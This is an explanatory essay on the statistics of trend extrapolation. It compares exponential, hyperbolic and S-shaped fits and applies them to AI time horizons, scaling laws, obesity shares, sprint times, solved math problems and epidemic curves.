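All three singularity dates have now passed. gjm's exponential gives a time horizon of about 24 hours for late November 2026, when METR's longest estimate for a public model was about 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

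### Why very different forecasts can fit equally well

gjm also tried two other curves. A double exponential, whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, looked almost identical to the exponential over the record and had a similar error, but it forecast much faster growth. An S-shaped curve looked just as good and had a lower error, as one would expect from a formula with more adjustable numbers, and it forecast much slower growth.

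On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line, a double exponential bends upwards and an S-curve eventually bends downwards. These curves can be hard to tell apart over a short record, because a gentle bend is roughly a parabola and a straight line can stay close to it. Beyond the record, the gap between them grows roughly with the square of the distance from the record's middle. If the largest gap within the record is d, it reaches 7d when the forecast extends half the record's length past its end, and 17d when it extends the full length. Gaps on a logarithmic scale are ratios, so a largest difference of 10% within the record becomes a factor of 1.1^17, or about 5, at the full length. A curve that bends upwards would then be about 5 times the exponential and one that bends downwards by the same amount about a fifth of it, so the two would differ by a factor of about 25.

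METR's data are too noisy to show a 10% bend. METR (2026) put the error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. For example, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A more elaborate analysis ran into the same difficulty. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* starts from the results on individual tasks and estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each model. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They fit about equally well, but the date at which the time horizon passes one month varies widely:

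| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential time horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

These dates are averages, each with a range of a year or more around it. A commenter objected that the analysis left out models from before 2024, data that might rule out some of the shapes. The author added them, and the shapes still fit about equally well.

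### How to find a singularity in ordinary growth

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is satire, but it explains its procedure clearly enough to show how curve fitting can produce a singularity date. Pedersen tries a series of dates T and, for each one, fits a hyperbola of the form k/(T − t) + c to each of his five measures of AI progress.

If he adds up the squared errors for all five measures, the best-fitting date is always the latest one he tries, so a search that stops in 2100 would return 2100. This happens because straight lines fit most of the measures best, and a hyperbola whose singularity is far away is almost straight over a few years.

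Pedersen knows this, so he looks for measures whose fit peaks at a date inside the search range. Only the count of research papers has such a peak. When he leaves it out, the date moves to the edge of the range, and dropping any other measure doesn't change the date. After a reader pointed out errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond.

Even a clear peak isn't evidence of a singularity. Pedersen's test compares a hyperbola with a straight line, so a series that curves upwards for any reason can pass it. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every year, could have values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0 to 3. The best-fitting hyperbola still has a singularity near year 4.8 and explains 99.97% of the variance, compared with 92% for a straight line. A search for a singularity needs to test an exponential fit too, or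 exponential growth will look hyperbolic.

### Charging for extra parameters

Once every candidate has been fitted and judged on the same scale, the comparison still favours flexible curves. A hyperbola with a free exponent has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two, and the third can only reduce the error. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges for it. With normally distributed errors,

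AIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + 2k

where n is the number of data points, SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the noise. The curve with the lowest AIC wins. For small samples the charge is too low, so statisticians add a correction:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With 24 data points, the hyperbola's squared error must be 11% lower than the exponential's for the hyperbola to have the better AICc. With 12 points it must be about a third lower, and with six, 99% lower. For Pedersen's two-point Copilot series, which a hyperbola fits perfectly, the plain AIC would be minus infinity, the best score possible, and the AICc formula isn't valid because n − k − 1 is negative.

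An AIC calculated from errors in logarithms can't be compared directly with one calculated from raw errors. Adding twice the sum of the logarithms of the data to the AIC from logarithms makes the two comparable.

The result also depends on what the analyst measures. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses AICc to compare an exponential with a hyperbola on two measures of the same AI models. The exponential scores better on METR's usual time horizon. The hyperbola scores better on an alternative measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired for comparison. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the results depend heavily on which models are included.

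Penalizing growth curves for extra parameters cannot correct for an unstable measure. The alternative measure of the horizon divides by the difference between two slopes, which describe how fast the reliability of models and of humans falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5 the slopes were −0.40 and −0.38, so the divisor was almost zero and the horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, up from 440 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This jump seemed to confirm the hyperbola, but if the humans had been about twice as reliable on the longest tasks, Claude's horizon would have been 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than the earlier model's 39.4.

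### A range of dates instead of one

A best-fitting singularity date says nothing about how much worse other dates would fit. A likelihood profile shows this. The analyst fixes the singularity at some date, adjusts all the other parameters to fit as well as they can, and records the squared error. Repeating this for many dates gives a curve of error against date. If the errors are normal, the likelihood of each date is proportional to SSE^(−n/2), and the approximate 95% range contains every date for which

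n × ln(SSE/smallest SSE) < 3.84

With 12 data points, the range includes every singularity date whose squared error is at most 38% above the smallest. A hyperbola with a free exponent approaches an exponential as its singularity moves towards infinity, so if the range has no upper end, the data haven't ruled out exponential growth.

Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, applied the method to stock-market bubbles, using a formula in which prices rise ever faster towards a critical date. For the Shanghai index, they used 180 days of prices up to its peak on 12 June 2015. The best-fitting critical date was in early July, with a squared error of 0.0597, but 18 June fitted almost as well, with an error of 0.0604. The likelihood of the July date was only 1.56 times that of the June date, too small a difference to choose between them,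 and the range of acceptable dates was very broad. They also caution that an ordinary profile can make this range too narrow, because it treats the other parameters as known once the date is fixed. They recommend a modified version that adds a penalty for this.

For AI time horizons, the range of forecasts that fit the data may be as wide as the range the analyst assumed at the start. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also fits a curve with a singularity, using a Bayesian method that starts with a range of plausible dates for the singularity and narrows it as the data allow. The range hardly changes, so the data contain almost no information about the date.

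### Dropping one point at a time

Another check is to leave out each data point in turn and see whether the forecast or the winning curve changes. The points at the ends of the record matter most, because extrapolation amplifies their errors, while an error in the middle only shifts the whole line slightly (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). With 11 evenly spaced points and a straight line extended ten steps further, 77% of an error in the last point passes into the forecast, against 9% for the middle point. If the line is fitted to logarithms, a last value that is too high by a factor of 2 makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.7, while the same error in the middle raises it by only 6.5%. This is a problem for forecasts from METR's time horizons, because the newest models have the widest error bars.

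In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI ranked eight curves, including a hyperbola, on four measures of AI ability. To decide how seriously to take each winner, it repeated the rankings with single points or short blocks of data left out. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of the repeats counted as one of the best. Several curves did, so Epoch AI found good evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures but couldn't settle on a growth rate.

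### Fitting the early data and forecasting the rest

Epoch AI based its rankings on hindcasts instead of on how well the curves fitted, and mainly compared the errors over the six months after each cut-off date. On the three accelerating measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for the rest. (Epoch AI used logarithms for METR's time horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

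A forecasting test like this can reverse a comparison based on fit. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied programs that collect algebraic rules by proposing equations and testing them. In five long runs, Rovai compared a power law, in which the number of rules grows as some power of time, with a similar curve that flattens out. When the curves were fitted to at least 200 of the 500 rounds, the flattening curve had the lower AIC in all five runs. But when Rovai fitted both curves to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law was more accurate in all five.

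Rovai ran the same test on two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. The table gives the typical size of the forecast errors, with the smaller error in bold:

| Data | Power law | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-finding program, five runs | **11 to 130 rules** | 78 to 504 rules |
| mathlib4, new files | 23,896 | **3,279** |
| Mathematical Components, changes to the code | **471** | 31,704 |

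For Mathematical Components, both curves explained 99.53% of the variance over the full record, yet one forecast was 67 times as far out as the other. The flattening curve did clearly better on mathlib4, whose very fast growth has recently begun to slow.

The result for the five runs is less contradictory than it appears. The flattening curve may well describe all 500 rounds, since growth seemed to be just starting to slow at the end, but the first 100 rounds contained too little information to locate the ceiling. Rovai's description of the method also suggests that the power law was fitted to logarithms and the flattening curve to raw values, the same mistake as in the LessWrong dispute. That would have put the power law at a disadvantage in the AIC comparison and may have exaggerated its errors on mathlib4. It would also make the power law's five forecasting wins more convincing, because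 they came despite that disadvantage.

### The same lesson from neural scaling laws

AI developers rely on extrapolation when they decide how large a model to train. They train small models, fit a formula for how the error falls with more data or computing power, and extend it to sizes that would be expensive to test. These formulas, called neural scaling laws, usually combine a falling power law with a floor that the error never goes below:

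error = floor + A × x^(−α)

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, 2022) argued that researchers should judge such formulas by their forecasts. They trained an image-recognition model on up to 500 million examples and fitted curves with values of α from 0.24 to 0.40. The curves nearly overlapped, because a higher floor can compensate for a steeper fall. The best fit had α = 0.24, meaning that doubling the data removes 15% of the error above the floor. But the curve with α = 0.40, where doubling removes 24%, gave the best forecasts for one to two billion examples.

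They then compared four formulas on about 90 tasks. Their own had an extra parameter and gave the best forecasts in more than 70% of the image tasks, so extra flexibility sometimes helps. But these tests mostly extended the data by only a factor of two. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two scaling curves that went wrong further out, one before 10 times the fitted range and the other before 30 times.

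*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make α look less than half its true size.

Several later studies judge scaling laws by how well they forecast. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) chooses its formula by the error on data left out of the fit, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes such data in every plot. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that leaving out data at random makes the test close to interpolation, because each missing point lies between others that the formula has already fitted.

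*Skaling* (2026) compared a new formula with the widely used Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for model size and amount of data. It tested both on 112 held-back runs, which were the ones that used the most computing power. The new formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's error was highest, at 3.47%, on models with close to the best balance of size and data, which are the ones developers most want to predict.

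Even careful fitting can leave a wide range of possible forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, wrote an algorithm that divides the possible parameter values into regions and calculates the smallest error that any curve in each region could have. It discards regions that can't contain a good fit and splits the others into smaller ones until it finds a nearly optimal curve. A related search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that fit almost as well.

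In an artificial example from Mlodozeniec and Frei, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the computing power a model would need to reach a given error differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real datasets, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's choice differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor fitting, because the standard method's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. But the artificial example shows that better fitting doesn't always remove the ambiguity, and Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all the nearly optimal curves.

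## Which limits do ordinary trend models leave out?

Even the curve that best fits the data can leave out a limit on growth. Some measures are bounded by definition, since a share of a whole can't exceed 100 percent and a race can't take less than zero seconds. Some growth uses up a finite stock, such as the unsolved problems on a list. Roads, factories and hospitals can handle only a limited amount per hour or day. Growth also often requires more of some input, as expanding economies have usually needed more energy.

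Straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas include none of these limits. A logistic curve has a ceiling, but the forecaster has to know where to put it.

### More limits on one street

The geometric version of Korzekwa's crash forecast stays within the bound on the measure, because every gap between crashes is above zero, and within the finite stock, because it stops once every car in the world has crashed. But it leaves out the maximum flow of cars and the growth in traffic needed to supply the crashes.

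Suppose a lane carries at most 2,000 cars an hour, a round figure for a busy road, or one car every 1.8 seconds. In the forecast, the eleventh crash comes 2.0 seconds after the tenth, which is just within that limit. The twelfth comes 0.34 seconds later, which exceeds the limit while nearly all of the world's 1.47 billion cars are still undamaged.

Most streets are much quieter than that. If 1,000 cars a day pass the house and 2.4 a year crash, about one passing car in 150,000 crashes. Crashes can become much more frequent without extra traffic if a larger share of the passing cars crash. But that share can't exceed 100%, and it would have to by the ninth crash, which the forecast puts 65 seconds after the eighth. From then on, traffic would have to grow 5.7-fold with every crash.

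Wrecks also block the road. If clearing one takes an hour, the forecast fails at the seventh crash, which is predicted for 36 minutes after the sixth, when the road would still be blocked.

| Limit | Most crashes possible | First crash to break it | Time for every car to crash at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the wrecks | 1 an hour | 7th | 168,000 years |
| Traffic on the street | 1,000 a day | 9th | 4,000 years |
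| Capacity of the lane | 2,000 an hour | 12th | 84 years |

Every other limit takes effect before the number of cars in the world, which is the obvious limit and the one the commenter used. Applying even the loosest limit in the table lengthens the forecast from less than a week to 84 years.

### When will every American be overweight?

Even serious forecasts have broken the simplest kind of limit, such as the fact that a share of a population cannot exceed 100%. *Will all Americans become overweight or obese?* (Wang and colleagues, 2008) reported that the share of American adults who were overweight or obese had been rising by 0.77 percentage points a year. At that rate, the share would reach 86.3% in 2030 and 100% in 2048, after which the trend would exceed 100%.

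In the same projections, every adult is overweight by 2048, yet some groups don't reach 100% until decades later. This contradiction arises because each group and the total follow separate straight lines. Black women reach 100% in 2034, and at the same rate they would be above 110% by 2048. In the total, impossible values like this offset the groups that are still below 100%.

In surveys that measured people's height and weight, the combined share was 66.3% in 2003–04 and 72.0% in 2021–23 (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026, *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults*). The straight line gives about 81% for the later survey.

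The forecast for obesity alone did better for a while. Wang and colleagues projected that 51.1% of adults would be obese in 2030, up from 32.2% in 2003–04. Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) warned that linear forecasts like this one probably overstated future obesity, because growth had recently slowed. The 2011–12 survey fit their warning, with 34.9% of adults obese, compared with 38.0% on a straight line between Wang's two figures. By 2017–18 the rate was back near the line, at 42.4%, but in the latest survey it was 40.3%, below the line's 45.7%. Some of this movement is noise, because these surveys have standard errors of up to 1.9 points.

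In 2017–18, the obesity share was exactly on its trend line, but the combined share of people who were overweight or obese was already 4 points below its own. Someone who goes from overweight to obese adds to the obesity share but not to the combined one. The combined share can rise only when people who are neither overweight nor obese gain weight, and there were fewer and fewer of them.

### Straight lines on the log-odds scale

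The usual remedy for an impossible percentage is to fit the line to log-odds. If p is the share written as a fraction, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of zero. A share of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.2, and a share of 99% has odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of 4.6. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line in log-odds can rise forever without the share reaching 100%. Along that line, the odds are multiplied by the same factor every year, and the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

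A small step in log-odds changes a share p by p(1 − p) times the step, so at 66.3%, a rise of 0.77 points a year equals 0.0345 a year in log-odds. The table compares the two ways of continuing from there.

| | 2021–23 | 2030 | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 81% | 86% | 100% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 79% | 83% | 90% |
| Measured | 72% | | |

The log-odds line avoids the absurd result in 2048, but for 2021–23 it is only 2 points closer to the actual figure. A ceiling of 100% explains little of the slowdown, because growth also slowed on the log-odds scale, from 0.0345 a year to about 0.014. The true ceiling may be lower than 100%, or the causes of weight gain may have changed, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

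A more recent forecast flattens much earlier. Ng, Dai and colleagues combined 12 models in *National-level and state-level prevalence of overweight and obesity* (2024), some of which give extra weight to recent years. They forecast that 81.1% of men and 82.1% of women aged 25 and over will be overweight or obese in 2050. Like the 2008 forecast, theirs assumes that past trends continue, although they expect new anti-obesity drugs to become a key treatment.

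### Women sprinters and the year 2156

Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, fitted straight lines to a century of winning times in the Olympic 100-metre finals. The women's times were falling faster than the men's, and the lines cross just before the 2156 Games, where the women's champion would win in 8.079 seconds and the men's in 8.098. The 95% interval for the first Games at which the women's champion is faster runs from 2064 to 2788. They also tried more complicated curves but found no evidence that these fitted better.

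Kenneth Rice replied in *Nature* that a more interesting race would take place in about 2636, when the same analysis predicts times below zero. Mark Twain made the same kind of joke in 1883, when he used the lower Mississippi's past shortening to calculate that it would be a mile and three-quarters long in 742 years. Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a case study from a course on misleading statistics, extends the trend lines back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC and gets a winning time of about 40 seconds, the pace of a brisk walk. It treats the original paper as tongue-in-cheek.

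Another reply in *Nature* criticised the data. One winner every four years makes a small and noisy sample. The average of the ten best times each year uses 40 times as many results, and it clearly follows a curve. A straight line had held up in the comparison with other curves partly because there were too few points to show a bend.

The forecasts for the next few Games were reasonable. Calling Bullshit added the results for 2008, 2012 and 2016, and all were inside the original confidence intervals. But the three new results flattened the women's line enough to move the crossing by more than 80 years. In Paris in 2024, Julien Alfred won the women's final in 10.72 seconds and Noah Lyles the men's in 9.79. The 2004 lines give 10.30 and 9.55 for that year, and both errors are larger than the margins Tatem and colleagues gave for 2008.

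Taking logarithms would prevent times below zero, but it wouldn't make the forecast credible. If each line kept falling at its 2008 percentage rate, the women would overtake the men around 2190, with a time of about 7.9 seconds. Zero is a true lower bound on sprint times, but it is too far below what any runner can do to affect the forecast much, so a useful bound has to come from knowledge about running.

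### A common scale for saturated AI tests

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and usually report the percentage of correct answers. When the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and scores can hardly rise even if the systems keep improving.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place many benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

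score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In log-odds, the formula becomes

log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

With a single benchmark, capability is just the log-odds of the score in different units. The formula is more informative when it combines benchmarks. Two AI models may both score 99% on an easy test but differ widely on a hard one, and scores from models tested on both show how much harder the second test is. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

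Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which the formula converts to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A further capability gain of 1.05 over GPT-5 would raise the WinoGrande score by only 4 or 5 points.

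The capability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit used no dates. The common scale removes the artificial ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee a steady trend. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimates capability over the next year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after that date. A slowdown in the growth of computing power could instead make forecasts too high.

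Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the scale. If a benchmark contains mistakes, a perfect AI model can't score 100%, so the formula's estimate of its ability will be too low. As in the log-odds obesity forecast, the true ceiling is below the assumed one. Almost every model fails the newest and hardest benchmarks, so there is little information about how hard they are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

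A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark, and several do worse than it predicts on a benchmark that involves images.

### A list of a hundred open problems

A count of solved problems has a ceiling for a different reason, because the list contains a fixed number of problems. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often. During a wave of AI results, 32 of them were resolved in six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 70 times the earlier average.

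At 32 solved every six months, the other 68 problems on this list would run out in about 13 months, or about half that time if the pace doubled. The trend has to end soon even if AI systems keep improving, because a theorem stays proved, as djbinder notes.

The count could also grow more slowly even if AI systems got no worse at mathematics. If they solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, they would solve about 22, 15 and 10 problems in the next three half-years. The remaining problems are likely to be harder on average, which would slow the count further, but better AI systems would speed it up.

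A trend in solved problems can continue for longer if the list of problems is longer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. That is about 9% of the problems, or 6% if we count only full solutions. But the results covered 90 problems on an AI-made list of the top 500, which is 18% of that list. A forecaster could get very different dates for the end of open problems by choosing a different list. Mathematicians also keep posing new problems, which no fixed list includes.

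We can't correct for the difficulty of open problems the way Ho and colleagues do for benchmarks, because their method needs scores from many models on each benchmark, and an open problem has no solutions to compare. Nobody can be sure how hard an open problem is until someone solves it.

### What a ceiling doesn't tell you

People often argue about the exact height of the ceiling that will end a trend, but how much it matters depends on the type of growth. A tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so a ceiling ten times as high delays the end of exponential growth by 3.3 doubling times. The table shows the effect on quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 0.1 a year.

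| Growth | Reaches 100 | Reaches 1,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | year 990 | year 9,990 | 9,000 years |
| Exponential | year 46 | year 69 | 23 years |
| Hyperbolic | year 9.90 | year 9.99 | 33 days |

When growth is fast, a rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough to set a latest possible date for the end of the trend. This doesn't make the trend likely to last that long, because other limits may come first, as they did on Korzekwa's street.

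In 2011, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if the world's energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. A tenfold error in the figure for the Sun's output would change that time by only a century. This is a strong argument that energy use can't grow forever. But ten years of growth at 2.3% would raise energy use by only about 26%, and the Sun's output doesn't help us predict whether that will happen. Fuel prices, new power stations and more efficient machines matter far more over a decade.

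Adding a ceiling to a growth model, even the correct one, hardly changes a short forecast while the quantity is far below it. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate at 1% of the ceiling is 99% of its early value. At 10% it is still 90%, so a forecast made then that ignores the ceiling will be nearly right about the next doubling. But it will be badly wrong about the fourth, because an exponential would hit the ceiling after only 3.3 doublings.

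Quantities with the same upper limit can stop growing in different ways. A logistic curve flattens smoothly, but many real quantities don't. For example, when too many cars enter a busy road, traffic slows to a crawl, and the road can then carry fewer cars an hour than it did before the jam.

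## Can a turning point be read from early data?

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling from other evidence can try to estimate it by fitting a logistic curve to the growth so far. A successful fit would also date the turning point, because a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. But logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost the same at the start.

### Two ceilings with the same beginning

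Rearranging the logistic formula shows why:

1/x = 1/E + 1/K

K is the ceiling, and E is the exponential the curve follows at first. While x is small, 1/E is much larger than 1/K, so the ceiling hardly affects the sum. The table compares two curves with the same E and ceilings of 100 and 1,000. The last column gives each curve's current percentage growth rate as a share of its early rate.

| Share of the lower ceiling | Curve with ceiling 100 | Curve with ceiling 1,000 | Gap | Growth rates |
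|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.9% | 99% and 99.9% |
| 10% | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.9% | 90% and 98.9% |
| 50% | 50.0 | 90.9 | 82% | 50% and 90.9% |

By the time the gap between the two curves is obvious, the lower one has already reached its turning point. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that before then, the forecaster is trying to tell apart two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates.

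The task is harder than the table suggests, because the table treats the early growth rate as known. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from the same data. If we lower the second curve's growth rate by about 4% and adjust its starting value slightly, it stays within about 1.2% of the first curve from 1 to 10. A similar adjustment keeps the two curves within roughly 12% up to 50. METR's estimates of AI time horizons are much less precise than that.

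Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would determine its value. The ceiling of a true logistic curve is identifiable, since three perfect measurements determine the whole curve. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that this depends on knowing that the curve is logistic. They describe a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Any precision in a ceiling estimated by fitting a logistic curve to such data comes from the assumed formula.

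Something similar can happen in less artificial cases. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics with very different levels of immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely, so any forecast based on the first 18 days of counts would have been the same for both.

### How much of the curve is enough?

Constance Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (2020) shows the problem in an animation. She generated noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as more points arrived. The fits were very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong after more than 40 points, when growth was roughly linear. They matched the true curve only once the data began to level off. Crozier's points came from the same kind of curve she was fitting, which a forecaster can't count on with real data.

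*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) measures this with a planned 1,000 simulated fits, each to 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and varies how much of the curve the points cover.

| Data extend to | Fitted ceilings |
|---|---|
| 12% of the ceiling | fitting failed |
| 50% | fitting failed |
| 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

This was a hard test for the early data because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 everywhere, which is larger than the curve itself until the curve reaches 5% of its ceiling. A commenter tried a much larger sample of 10,000 points from the early part and recovered the growth rate well, but the ceiling and the timing were still poorly determined.

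Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis had measured these errors more systematically in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data, varying the noise and the share of the curve covered, and published tables of the errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. This rule is more encouraging than the table above, partly because the table reports the most extreme fits instead of a 90% range.

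The errors grow quickly when less of the curve is known. Debecker and Modis's *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (2020) revisits their simulated fits to the first 20% of a curve, in which a growth rate only 10% lower could go with a ceiling twice as high. A forecaster at that stage would therefore need a very accurate growth rate to say much about the ceiling.

Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, after some 15,000 to 20,000 fits to real data, that fitting programs generally underestimate the ceiling. He compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights on the points and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

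Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in a small experiment. They took five noisy points from before the turning point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method that initially treated all values between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average starting guess was therefore 1, the correct value. Over 500 trials, the updated estimates averaged 0.88. When the researchers supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04.

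They also noticed that fitted turning points tend to fall close to the date of the forecast, with a ceiling about twice the current level. In one simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real one arrived, around day 20. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the turning point as a lower bound. This is useful but not guaranteed to hold, since some fitted ceilings in the table above were too high, and those missed by more than the ones that were too low.

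### The peak of an epidemic

*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain using an epidemic model in which people can enter and leave lockdown. In this model, a lockdown always slows the growth in cases. If it is strict enough, cases peak and decline, but otherwise they keep growing exponentially at a lower rate. The two outcomes can look alike for weeks, so a slowdown doesn't show that a peak is coming.

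Castro and colleagues fitted the model to the number of active cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March. Different parameter values fitted the data well but produced different projections. The epidemic peaked in 26% of the projections and kept growing in the other 74%. The actual peak came around 18 April. This doesn't refute the forecast, because an outcome with a 26% probability is not surprising and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, just after the data ended.

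The end date of the epidemic remained uncertain even with data from after the peak. Forecasts based on figures up to 9 May gave a range of about three months, centred on the end of October, for when cases would fall below 1,000.

To find out how much of the uncertainty came from poor data, Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to perfect artificial data from an epidemic that the lockdown fails to control. With data from the growing phase alone, the range of possible paths was still wide, and the size and timing of the epidemic remained uncertain. But the model gave the lockdown only a 3% chance of success, so in this example clean data were enough to predict fairly well whether it would work.

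A model can fit early data closely and still give an unreliable forecast. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* reports logistic fits to French case counts from 4 to 20 March 2020. Every fit explained more than 99% of the variance, yet the forecasts were highly sensitive to the last data point. Leaving out days at the start of the outbreak changed the fits less than leaving out the latest days.

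### Forecasts that bent the trend too early

In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (2020), Lee, Lei and Mallick used S-curves to forecast that the United States would have 1,760,569 cases in total, 90% of them by 30 May and 99% by 16 July. They combined data from many countries to improve the fit, and they acknowledged that forecasts from early data are often misleading. The United States passed the forecast total around the end of May and had about 20 million recorded cases by the end of the year.

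Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir made a similar mistake about AIDS in 1990. Their projection, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, used Farr's law, a 19th-century rule that epidemics rise and fall along a roughly symmetrical bell-shaped curve. Under this rule, the rise can be used to predict the fall. Growth in new AIDS cases had started to slow, so they concluded that the epidemic in the United States had peaked in 1988, would nearly end by the mid-1990s and would total about 200,000 cases. The count passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995. A wider official definition of AIDS added cases from 1993, but the total had already exceeded the projection.

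Figures for a current epidemic can also change long after publication. When Modis updated his curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%. Revisions like these can ruin a fit that depends heavily on the latest points.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, collects more examples. One is the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Successive editions projected that yearly solar installations would level off or even fall slightly, but actual installations kept growing. Total capacity grows linearly when yearly installations are constant, so each edition in effect projected that exponential growth would end around its publication date. The agency presents these projections as scenarios that follow from particular policies, and it doesn't produce them by fitting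 logistic curves. But many readers used them as forecasts, and they were consistently too low.

Alexander's next example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow almost at once, but birth rates kept falling at about the same pace. He thinks South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile continued. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the UN was right to expect an eventual slowdown, but it couldn't work out from that limit when the slowdown would begin.

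These cases show that forecasters have repeatedly bent a trend too early, but not how common the mistake is, because Alexander chose them for having failed. The straight-line forecasts of obesity and sprint times went wrong in the opposite way. A test on series that nobody picked for their outcome is a better guide. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, forecast the number of research papers in different technical fields, using S-curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent values and errors. The S-curves were about as accurate as ARIMA for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curves' percentage errors were about a hundred times larger than usual. Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA, the simpler method, particularly since forecasts are most useful for new technologies.

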